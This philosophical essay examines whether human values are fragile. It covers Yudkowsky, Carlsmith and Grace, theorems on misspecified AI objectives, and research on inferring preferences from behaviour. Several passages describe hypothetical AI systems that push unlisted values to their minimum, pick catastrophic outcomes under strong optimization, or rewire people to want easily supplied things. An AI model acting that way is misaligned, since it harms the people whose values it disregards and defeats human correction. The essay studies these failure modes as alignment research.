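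Other bounded views put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes. If this ceiling is low enough to respect common sense, the good things in a future can approach it fairly easily, and which future is better then depends on how the view treats bad things. Let g be the amount of good, b the amount of bad, and f a function that levels off. A view can apply f to each separately, giving f(g) + f(−b), or to the balance, giving f(g − b). For example, if f(z) = z/(1+|z|), a future with 5 units of good and no bad scores 0.83 either way. A future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad scores 0.41 under separate treatment, which makes it worse, but 0.90 under joint treatment, which makes it better.

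Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to treat good and bad things separately, but doing so makes a view extremely sensitive to suffering. A civilization could spread over every reachable star and contain only one star system's worth of bad things in total. If one system of good things provides more than half of the maximum value, and bad things count symmetrically, this civilization falls short of half the achievable value. On such a view, preventing suffering, an old and simple value, matters most at large scale, while the value of more pleasure levels off, as it does for other good things.

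Joint treatment produces an easygoing view, but its verdicts can change abruptly. A million galaxies of good things balanced by a million galaxies of bad ones would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views form a narrow and rather implausible group. Their case against the particular bounded functions they examine is strong, but it relies on intuitions about vast worlds, and anyone who accepts their linear alternative must reject an equally strong intuition about the guaranteed utopia.

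Moorhouse was less severe in his replies to readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He said that views were "not totally doomed" if they required only that a person's own "neck of the woods" be as they want it and that nothing elsewhere be morally repugnant. He also warned that a low score doesn't imply an empty world, since a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has had so far.

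One reader of the series agreed that the target is narrow but questioned whether to aim at it. Since humanity will probably miss, by the series' account, the reader thought it wiser to improve the institutions that move society towards better conditions, and to settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. The fastest-growing value dominates because of the largest possible futures, so someone who takes this advice has less reason to let that value decide everything.

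### Comparing values without a common scale

The calculation with ten billion units assumed that the person's two values can be measured on the same scale. That assumption is reasonable for one person, because their choices reveal how they trade one value against the other. It is much less clearly reasonable when the values belong to different people, or to different moral theories that someone is undecided between.

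One alternative is to measure each value against the most it could achieve with all the resources, which in the example is 10,000 for the detailed value and 10¹⁰ for the simple one. If both maximums count as 1, the best split gives the detailed value about 434 million units, or 4.3% of the resources. The detailed value then reaches 86% of its maximum and the simple value reaches 96%. Dropping the detailed value would now lose 45% of the total, up from one part in 4.5 million, only because the scale has changed.

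Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this kind of scaling between moral views because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the method would have had to cut the weight of an unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer to set the scale using something both views agree on. For instance, an unbounded view and a bounded one, which puts a ceiling on the value of good things, may treat suffering identically, so suffering can set the scale for both. On that scale, the unbounded view has more at stake in the best futures.

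This conclusion is tentative, and a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* gives an argument against it. Someone with an unbounded view who didn't yet know what the world was like would want most of their influence to be in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in this one, perhaps an infinite amount. That would leave them with very little influence here.

People now alive may also have a special claim. Much of what they want for themselves, such as a home, the company of particular friends and the use of their own language, takes few resources, and extra resources soon add little. If a good future has to treat them well, and more happiness for strangers can't make up for failing them, then a future that gave up all these things for greater total happiness would be bad. Someone who counts only the total will disagree, but that disagreement is about what to measure, and we can't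 settle it by looking at how value grows with resources.

Even people who disagree about this may be able to divide the future. Forethought imagines one group that a common-sense utopia would almost fully satisfy and another that wants to maximize total wellbeing. If the first group got the Milky Way and the second got all the other reachable galaxies, each would have nearly everything it wanted. Such bargains are far harder between two groups with linear values, because any galaxy given to one group is a full loss to the other.

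The outcome may depend on when people bargain. Many people have preferences like those in the ten-billion-unit example, with some wants that level off and another that grows linearly. If they bargained now, securing the wants that level off might give them most of what they care about. If they waited until they were very rich, those wants would already be met, and they would be bargaining over the linear one. A detailed value also survives only if someone with a share of the resources still wants it and others allow them to pursue it. Forethought warns that under majority rule, most people might ban something they cared little about but a minority prized, however few resources it used.

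## Whether losing one part of human value ruins the rest

Most of the calculations about growing resources added values together, so dropping one value lost only what it had contributed. But in *Value is Fragile*, a post of 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that losing one part of human value can make a future almost worthless. Dai made his remarks about salt and sugar in the comments on this post.

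### Minds that lack one thing

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with every human value except boredom. The mind works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. The experience may be full of love and beauty, but the future contains nothing else.

In another example, the mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done neither. A third mind has every human value except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was less confident about this case because he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible.

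He claimed that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value, though not every blow would. He didn't want the future to resemble the present. If things went well, he expected strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he would never understand. But he thought such a future would exist only if something worked to create it, using standards that distinguish an improvement from a mere change. He thought those standards exist only in human brains.

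Some readers objected that any capable agent would need boredom, since a machine that kept digging in an exhausted mine would never find more gold. Yudkowsky's answer uses the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Someone spending a month in a strange town might try several restaurants and then keep going back to the best one. Trying another is useful only while it might be better, so an agent that cares only about results will explore for a while and then repeat its best option. Humans want some novelty even when they already know what is best. Yudkowsky called this form of boredom a particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce. He rated the chance of finding it in an evolved alien species as "medium", the chance of something like pleasure and pain as high, and the chance of a sense of humour as low.

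Yudkowsky therefore regarded boredom as accidental but indispensable. Dai, who had doubts about boredom, had treated a taste's accidental origin as a reason not to make it permanent. If Yudkowsky is right, a value's origin is a poor guide to how much damage losing it would do.

The LessWrong Wiki's summary of Yudkowsky's thesis compares human value to a telephone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. A commenter in a later discussion replied that if you lose one of the ten numbers in your phone book, the other nine still work. The dispute is about whether human values are more like the digits of a single phone number or the separate numbers in a phone book.

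### Sums, products and minimums

Suppose human value has ten parts, each scored from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully present). We can combine the scores by averaging them, multiplying them or taking the lowest. One future has nine parts at 1 and is missing the tenth. Another has all ten parts at 0.9.

| Way of combining | Nine parts at 1, one at 0 | All ten parts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
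| Product | 0 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.9 |

If total value is the average of ten parts, losing one part removes a tenth of it, but if total value is their product or minimum, losing one part removes all of it. The product also falls sharply when many parts are each slightly wrong. A hundred parts at 0.9 have a product of about 0.00003, while their average and minimum are still 0.9.

This explains why people can misunderstand each other about fragility. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Dai suggested that many human values would survive naturally if no single AI took over. Another commenter replied that the number of survivors doesn't matter if losing one critical value would ruin the future, and that Dai hadn't said whether there are such values. The survival of many values is reassuring if values combine as an average, but if they combine as a product, the survivors may be worth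 nothing.

Small pleasures seem to add up, so losing one leaves the value of the others mostly intact. Someone who loses the taste for salt may enjoy meals less, but the loss doesn't spoil their marriage or their interest in history, and other pleasures can make up for it. Bodily needs are closer to a minimum, where the least-met need limits how well a person does. Extra food doesn't help a person who has no water. Some people also judge a society by how its worst-off members live, which applies a minimum across people instead of across kinds of value.

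Consciousness is the clearest case of a multiplier. Pleasure requires someone to feel it, and companionship between two unconscious machines seems to lack what people want from companionship. Contact with reality multiplies fewer values. Friendship and discovery seem to lose most of their worth if the friend or the discovery is imaginary, but a warm bath can be just as pleasant in a simulation.

Even consciousness may not multiply everything. Some people think that a planet covered in forest would have value if no conscious being ever lived there. The value of a future, V, might then look like this:

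V = c(p + k + h) + n

Here c is consciousness, p is pleasure, k is knowledge, h is humour and n is untouched nature. If all five equal 1, the total is 4. Losing humour reduces it to 3, while losing consciousness reduces it to 1. This invented formula is too simple, but it shows how a set of values can keep most of its worth after losing one part, yet lose most of it without another.

It is hard to believe that every human taste is a multiplier. If humour were one, the life of somebody who had never enjoyed a joke would be worthless, however much that person loved their children or learned about the stars. Few people would accept that about humour, and even fewer would accept it about a taste for salt. Giving humour a small exponent in the product doesn't solve the problem. With an exponent of 0.001, reducing humour to a hundredth of its full level lowers the total by less than half a percent,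 but removing it still lowers the total to zero.

Boredom is a harder case. Most people probably dislike the thought of one experience repeated forever, but they may disagree about whether it would be worthless or just much worse than a varied future. In "An Even Deeper Atheism" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that several of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience, or with one in which people had ideal experiences in simulations. For these friends, neither boredom nor contact with reality is a multiplier. Yudkowsky's examples are most persuasive to readers who already share his reaction to them.

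### Optimizing for values that are slightly wrong

Even when the parts of value simply add up, a future can also go badly if something powerful pursues a slightly wrong description of them. Yudkowsky claimed that as someone randomly changed an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the future an AI built from it would fall rapidly.

This resembles Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to increase it. A school that judges its teachers by exam results may get better results and worse teaching. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the law to AI systems, where a gap between what developers intend and what a trained system pursues may cause little trouble in many situations but serious failures under strong optimization.

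Carlsmith sets out the most general version of the argument, though he doesn't endorse it. Suppose one utility function is right and another is slightly wrong. They mostly agree about the futures people can bring about today, but a very powerful agent chooses from a much larger range, where the two functions may no longer be correlated. If they aren't, we should expect the future that scores highest on the wrong function to be about as good as one chosen at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing anyone would want.

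Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander to show how views can agree in ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad under nearly all moral systems. Alexander compares these systems to train lines that share a track across a city and then run to opposite ends of the region. He jokes that utilitarianism, taken far enough, would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean people singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

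The weak step in the argument is the claim that the correlation disappears. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and that anyone who makes it needs to explain when and why the two functions diverge. If two functions differ only in the value they assign to salty food, their best futures might be the same in nearly every other respect, however powerful the agent is. In a later essay, he points out that people who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from most wrong targets, because a universe full of paperclips contains no suffering.

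*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two easily confused claims. One is that for every misspecified goal, some amount of optimization makes it dangerous. The other is that a single amount of optimization is dangerous for every misspecified goal. If only the first is true, a nearly correct goal could still be safe at any amount of optimization that people or machines will reach. Judging the danger from a particular AI requires knowing how wrong its goal is and how hard it will optimize, and neither claim provides those quantities.

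### What happens to the values left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replace the general worry with a theorem about one kind of error, in which the goal leaves out some of what people care about. They assume that:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health or free time, and more of any attribute is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute.
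- Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.
- The person gives a machine a goal that counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. More of each attribute on the list always scores higher.
- The machine improves its score as far as it can, and nobody stops it or changes its goal.

Every attribute missing from the machine's goal ends at its lowest possible level if the world settles into a final state. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final.

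The machine can reduce these attributes without being hostile to them, even if keeping them would take few resources. In the example with ten billion units of resources, a detailed value needed only 433 of them, but a machine whose goal leaves that value out would take all 433 if it had any use for them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it isn't always a disaster when an attribute falls to its minimum. Their example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the designers mention only revenue and engagement, with equal weight, the machine raises both to about 7.07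 and reduces the others to zero. The total is then 14.1, so leaving out half of the attributes loses about 30% of the achievable value.

The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much lower. For any level of utility, however bad, optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below it if at least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds for every incomplete goal of the kind described, provided that, for any given amount of utility, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that changing the world without limit in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than that amount.

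A small example shows why the minimum level of an attribute matters so much. Let two attributes x and y share 10 units of resources, so that x + y can't exceed 10, and let each contribute 1 − 2⁻ᵃ to utility, where a is its level. An even split gives a total of about 1.94. Suppose the machine's goal includes only x. If y can't go below 0, the machine sets x to 10 and y to 0, and the total is about 1. If y can go down to −10, the machine sets x to 20 and y to −10, and the total is about −1,022.

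In this example, utility is the sum of separate contributions from the two attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such sums satisfy the theorem's condition whenever the extra utility per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero and the resources each attribute requires don't fall to zero. So adding values together doesn't by itself protect a future from ruin.

Humour is probably like the attribute that can't go below zero. A future can have no jokes, but a large negative quantity of humour is hard to imagine. If humour only adds to the total, leaving it out loses only what it would have contributed. Pain is different, because a world can always contain more of it. If a goal omits the relief of suffering, and allowing suffering frees resources for something the goal includes, the loss could be enormous. The wish for suffering to end is also one of the simplest human values,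 so on this point the theorem gives a reason to protect a simple value before most idiosyncratic ones.

### Correct trade-offs and continuing correction

A complete list of values isn't enough to prevent the problem. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an account of work at Dovetail Research, considers a machine whose objective includes every attribute people care about but trades them off at different rates than people do. In its example, an AI manages a restaurant and optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the AI gives the number of meals too much weight, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely and buy the cheapest ingredients.

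In some possible states, no attribute can rise unless another falls. The work proves that a machine that values every attribute, but with the wrong weights, will at worst end up in whichever of these states people like least. If people would be fairly happy with all of them, wrong weights can't do much damage. If some are terrible, the machine could end up in one of them even though its goal includes every value.

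Another result involves a railway junction with two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. An AI gives the first three settings the same ratings as people do but rates the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. For worlds with a continuous range of states, the same work shows that such an error can always fit into a region so small that the AI's values still pass the model's test of similarity to people's values.

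These results prove that ruinous errors exist, but the Dovetail account acknowledges that they don't show how often such errors would occur. One natural way to estimate the frequency is to treat simpler goals as more likely, but this estimate also depends on the choice of universal machine, and changing the machine can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss in their model. If the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute at its present level, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the goal so that at each step it mentions the attributes that matter most at the margin, replacing it before the others fall too far. The second method works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.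 If the machine might waste resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

If the two methods are combined, a person needs to tell the machine about only two attributes at a time, the ones that matter most and least at the margin, so long as the machine leaves all the others unchanged. If the person repeats this often enough, the world approaches the best possible state, even though the machine never receives a complete description of human values. The details of those values still affect the outcome, as preserving them requires, because people consult them at every step. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that propose limiting optimization to reduce the harm from misspecified goals.

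### Whether small errors are fatal

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that getting values slightly wrong would destroy everything. Yudkowsky's examples leave out something enormous, such as consciousness, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. People make that kind of mistake when they write descriptions by hand, but a machine that learned what faces look like from many pictures would be unlikely to. Any errors it made would be spread over many small features. Grace expects that a machine could learn about human flourishing in a similar way, and that its errors would do less damage than those in a definition written by hand.

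In the example with ten parts, this replaces one part at 0 with ten parts at 0.9. If the parts form an average or a minimum, the future is worth 0.9. If they form a product, it is worth 0.35, and much less with many more parts. Grace's argument therefore works well against the danger of a missing part, but it works against an accumulation of small errors only if we also assume that most parts of value don't multiply one another.

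Critics reply that recognizing something is different from optimizing for it. A machine may correctly identify faces in millions of ordinary pictures and still give its highest score to a strange pattern that no person would take for a face. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring future is looking for such cases. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that every imperfect description of human values gives its highest score to a disastrous future. It also depends on the agent searching without restraint, which it might not do.

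Grace also questions the assumption that people will get only one chance to get AI's values right. If an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever, an error in those values is permanent. If AI systems gradually become a larger part of the world and people can still modify or replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. She points out that individuals, companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what is broadly good, while law and social pressure push them back toward it. She finds this situation fairly alarming, but thinks it isn't obvious that imperfect AI would make it worse.

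The theorem supports her emphasis on correction, since continuing correction is one way to avoid its bad result. It also shows that correction requires people to notice what is falling, still care about it and have the power to change the goal. A value that nobody remembers to check can disappear unnoticed. Yudkowsky writes that when the "targeting information disappears, so does the good outcome". Whether anyone could restore it afterwards is a separate question.

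### Luck and other people's values

Hanson commented under the post that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's arguments and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce humanlike values, or whether good values became unlikely only at the stage after ours. This is a fair challenge, because evolution didn't aim at anything people would call good, yet it led to a world containing much that they value. Perhaps another unguided process could do the same.

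Yudkowsky replied that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, and that a species with other values would also have considered its own history fortunate. So evolution's apparent success is poor evidence that later processes will produce things humans value. The reply doesn't settle how closely another set of values has to match ours before we would find something good in its results. Yudkowsky estimates that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might have boredom, and would probably have no sense of humour. On his account of what is essential, its civilization could still contain a good deal of worth.

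Carlsmith says the general argument for fragility also applies to differences between people. If almost any difference in values would ruin a strongly optimized future, then other people's ideal futures may be nearly worthless to you. He imagines classical utilitarians who develop slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and each fill the universe with their own version. They would be "paperclippers" to one another, after an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips.

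Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that you couldn't trust even your own later self with the future, because people's values change when they read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks many people would do far better with unlimited power than a paperclip maximizer would, and in his later essay he says he wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various people would choose after reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

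One way to avoid the extreme conclusion is to suppose that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. Another way is for people to care about one another's wishes. If the person with power wants your life to go well by your standards, your values influence the future even if that person doesn't share them.

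Carlsmith also suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining a single agent with total control. People with different values have mostly lived together under a balance of power, so they have never had to find out what each of them would do with the whole universe. A reader of his essay added that population growth fills the world with people whose values differ somewhat and reduces each person's share of power. Yet hardly anyone, the reader argued, would be better off with 800 million people on Earth instead of 8 billion. This shows that living among people with different values can be good for you, but the comparison applies only where nobody rules alone. A balance of power isn't enough, since a balance among several machines with different goals, all worthless to people, would leave no place for anything people care about.

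The comparison between people is especially useful for idiosyncratic values, because much of what differs between people is idiosyncratic detail, such as what they find funny or which music moves them. If each such detail were essential, everyone should expect a future shaped by almost anyone else to be nearly worthless. Most people don't react that way to the thought of a happy civilization with unfamiliar jokes and music. Their reaction is only an intuition about a distant case, but so is the horror at endless repetition that makes the boredom example persuasive.

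### Which parts are essential

The values whose loss seems ruinous can be simple. "Don't repeat the same experience forever" and "make sure that somebody is conscious" are both short instructions to a person who already knows human life. So even if losing one value would ruin the rest, that gives no general reason to rank complex values above simple ones.

The argument that losing one part of human value ruins the rest counts against relying on a single simple value. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a genie that will enforce any consistent moral theory exactly and throughout the universe. If the theory is to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that all repeat one pleasant experience. An equally powerful machine told to minimize human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy people's desires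 might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. Adding a few other simple values, such as freedom, survival and variety, would rule out much of this, even without arbitrary values such as a taste for salt or a sense of humor.

Some fine detail is essential because it is part of the definition of a major value, as with the detail in the description of pleasure. A machine that couldn't tell real friendship from a convincing imitation could spoil every future friendship, whereas losing a preference for a certain funeral tune would leave the rest of a person's values unchanged.

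People often won't know which kind of detail they are dealing with, and that uncertainty affects the calculation in Dai's argument. In the earlier example, dropping the idiosyncratic values reduced a future's worth from 100 to 95 but raised its chance of success from 10% to 20%. Suppose those values might be essential, so that a future without them would be worth nothing. Dropping them is still the better choice if the probability that they are essential is below about 47%. If dropping them raised the chance of success only from 10% to 11%, the limit would be about 4%.

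## Whether keeping the detail puts the rest at risk

Dai's 2008 argument concludes that people can be right to give up lesser values if this makes the greater ones safer. In the example that introduced the argument, trimming was clearly better because it doubled the chance of success and lost only a twentieth of the value, but real choices may be much closer.

Suppose a full plan tries to keep every human value and succeeds with probability p. A trimmed plan gives up a share s of all value and succeeds with probability q. If a complete success is worth 1 and a failure is worth nothing, the full plan has an expected value of p and the trimmed plan has an expected value of q(1 − s). The trimmed plan is better when

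q(1 − s) > p, which is the same as s < 1 − p/q

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, trimming is better only if the dropped values make up less than one sixth of the total. The limit depends heavily on how likely the full plan was to succeed in the first place, even if trimming always adds ten percentage points:

| Full plan succeeds | Trimmed plan succeeds | Trimming is better if it loses less than |
|---|---|---|
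| 1% | 11% | 91% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

So someone who thinks the full plan is almost hopeless should accept a very reduced future if that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, while an optimist should give up only minor things for the same increase.

If the dropped part is essential, s equals 1 and no gain in safety justifies dropping it. More often, people will be unsure whether it is essential. If e is the probability that it is, the trimmed plan is better when q(1 − e)(1 − s) > p. With p = 0.5, q = 0.6 and dropped values that otherwise make up 5% of the total, e has to be below about 12%. The limit was 47% when trimming raised the chance of success from 10% to 20%.

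A failed attempt may also have some value f other than zero, in which case trimming is better when s < (q − p)(1 − f)/q. With the same p and q, the limit on s falls from one sixth to one twelfth if failure is worth half as much as success. It rises to one third if failure is as bad as success is good, perhaps because it fills the future with suffering, so people who fear that kind of failure can reasonably give up more to avoid it.

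All of this assumes q is higher than p. Whether dropping a value makes the others safer depends on how people get values into a machine.

### Writing values down or having a machine learn them

Suppose programmers write out each human value separately and get each one right with probability 0.99. If a single error ruins the future, they succeed about 90% of the time with ten values, 37% with a hundred, and almost never with a thousand. On these assumptions Dai is right, and the programmers should keep the list short even if they lose a great deal.

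But a wrong description of the taste for salt would normally spoil only the taste for salt. If every error affects only the value it concerns, including a value can't hurt the others, and leaving it out guarantees the loss that an error would have caused. Dai's premise holds only if errors spread to other values. That could happen if, for example, the programmers forgot that people want only a little salt. A machine that counted every extra gram as equally good might eventually use most of its resources on salt. Trimming would prevent that, but so would a limit on how much any minor value can count.

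Few people now expect anyone to write out such a list. A 2017 technical agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, proposed that machines learn human intentions from examples, the way they learn to recognize cats in photographs (quoted in Matthew Barnett, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, 2023).

A procedure for learning values might have a much shorter description than the values it finds. Arbital made this point about a function that would work out human values from evidence, in a passage that Barnett also quotes, but added that every formal proposal up to 2017 had quickly failed. If such a procedure worked, learning a thousand values might be hardly riskier than learning ten, since the programmers would have to get one procedure right in either case.

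CEV is an ambitious version of this idea, and Dai objected that it relies on a process nobody understands. Programmers who write "prevent suffering" can at least read the instruction and argue about it. If they run a procedure that extrapolates what humanity would want, and the result is strange, they have no obvious way to tell whether it reflects moral growth or a bug.

Dai's complaint is a good reason to fear CEV, but it doesn't specifically count against idiosyncratic values. An AI that extrapolated only what people think about suffering and fairness would still need an account of what it means to extrapolate well. To escape the complaint, people would have to abandon extrapolation and write a short list of values by hand, and they would then have to define even "pleasure" for a machine.

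### Reading values off behaviour

In 2008, Dai suggested working out a person's morality from a brain scan, or from what the person says and does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour isn't enough to work out someone's preferences, even if we favour simple explanations.

The proof models a person as a reward function R, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a planner M, which turns R into behaviour B. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes as well as their intelligence. In symbols, M(R) = B. To learn the person's values, an observer has to split B into M and R. The proof assumes the observer already knows B perfectly, including what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

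For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the same behaviour. Consider a woman who salts her soup. Three odd explanations fit this and everything else she does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner makes her act as she does whatever her reward function is.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she never makes a mistake.
- At every moment she wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

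These three odd explanations are among the simplest available, so they can't be ruled out as contrived. Given the simplest pair of M and R that fits her behaviour, a short program can apply M to R to get B, and another short program can turn B into any of the three. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. This holds in any programming language where these operations are short, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language where they aren't.

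A similar trick reverses a person's values. If M and R fit her behaviour, you can also fit it by flipping the sign of R and using a planner that always does the opposite of what M would do with a given reward function. The two reversals cancel, and they add only a few bits. If she wants less suffering according to a sensible account, there is another account of about the same length in which she wants more of it and is consistently wrong about how to get it.

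Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the odd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that an account of what people want must separate their wants from their mistakes, and the mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of people's values would have to include the size of that difference. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and one person's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

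The theorem is a serious obstacle to learning values from behaviour, but shortening the list of values doesn't remove it. The reversed explanation is as much a problem for the wish for suffering to end as for the taste for salt. Simple values would be safer only if people wrote them down instead of inferring them.

To get further, the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the observer can't get them from observation. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being foolish.

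In their example, Alice is playing poker and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite wants lead to the same action. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which want she had, provided they knew which steps referred to the cards and which to Bob. This partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that getting the details of morality right requires looking at brains, though nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way.

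A machine that infers values may also have an incentive to change them. An appendix to the same paper describes a machine that can either leave a person alone or alter what the person does and seems to want. If the machine assigns a small probability to the altered wants counting as the person's real ones, it may score best by making the person want something very easy to supply. A demanding sense of humour would be an obvious thing to replace. This danger comes from the machine's freedom to alter people, so the remedy is to restrict that freedom. Leaving humour out of the machine's goals would make the danger worse.

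### Language models and the cost of detail

Novels, advice columns and court rulings contain many judgements about what people want and which actions are mistakes. Language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, train on enormous amounts of this writing. Training on it doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour, and taking a complaint as sincere requires a normative assumption. But developers can easily make that assumption, and if it is good enough, the detail of human values may take little effort to learn.

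Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was evidence of this. He asked how hard it is to build a function that people can consult to rate any outcome roughly as they would, and he thought GPT-4 was close to providing one. It usually did what its users intended, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones in text with a "fidelity approaching an average human". He expected later models to do the same with more than text.

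Barnett contrasted this with what people at MIRI expected. In a 2017 talk, one of them, Nate Soares, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares thought the scene was a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. He concluded that the complexity of human values mostly shows that machines should learn those values, and is little evidence of how hard it is to make an AI safe.

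Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing what an AI can predict from what it prefers, a distinction he would repeat in his 2024 note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He said the complexity of human values made them harder and more dangerous to get into an AI's preferences than a single bit. Barnett had claimed that MIRI treated two tasks as hard, specifying the values and making an AI care about them, and that specifying them now looked easier. He had not accused Yudkowsky of expecting machines to misunderstand people. The passages Barnett quotes support his claim. Soares, for example, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

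One commenter restated Barnett's idea as a very short program that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a fair summary. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. A third found the comparison unfair because a stranger doesn't know the situation and thinks too slowly to advise on every decision, while a language model built into the AI could share all of its information and keep up with it.

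Dai's premise depends on the length of the instruction. "Do what people would call good" covers humour, friendship and the taste for salt without naming them. To leave humour out, someone would have to add a clause and hope that the model could separate humour from friendship. If Barnett is right, leaving values out barely shortens the instruction at this stage and might even lengthen it.

The objection to Grace's comparison with faces applies here too, since GPT-4 may rate ordinary situations well and still give its highest rating to a terrible future. Barnett acknowledges that unwanted extreme solutions are a separate problem from complexity. He thinks it is unreasonable to demand better judgement than an ordinary human's, but no ordinary human has had to rate every possible future for a machine that will build the one rated highest.

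### Knowing values and acting on them

MIRI's agenda compares a machine that knows human values but doesn't act on them to people who know about natural selection. They understand that sex feels good because it led to offspring, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

Some commenters on Barnett's post doubted that current language models are machines of this kind. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and what evidence would distinguish the two. Another, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but he questioned whether powerful AI would care about them robustly, in new situations and under much stronger optimization. He said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that users couldn't trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters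 to catch the results.

The difference matters for Dai's argument because trimming might help with motives even if it doesn't help with knowledge. Yudkowsky's reply implies that a simpler target would be easier to get into an AI's preferences. He also expects attempts with current techniques to fail, and the arithmetic favours trimming most for people who expect failure. He therefore comes close to conceding Dai's premise about risk, but he denies that a future optimized for the trimmed values would be worth having.

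Another commenter suggested a reason to doubt that a simpler target helps. If a machine already knows a great deal about the world, its training tends to select whichever goals are simplest given that knowledge, among those that would produce good results in training. Dropping humour would make the intended goal simpler, but some unintended goal might still be simpler than the intended one with or without humour, in which case dropping it would gain nothing.

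MIRI's advice for a first powerful AI went further than Dai's. Another passage that Barnett quotes recommends starting with goals of limited scope instead of trying to solve all of morality at once. Yudkowsky's examples of what to instil in an AI were "low impact" and "soft optimization", which he said are not human values. Such a machine would value almost nothing that people care about. But if it stayed limited, people would keep their own values and could keep acting on them, so things missing from the machine's goals, such as jokes and friendship, would still shape the future.

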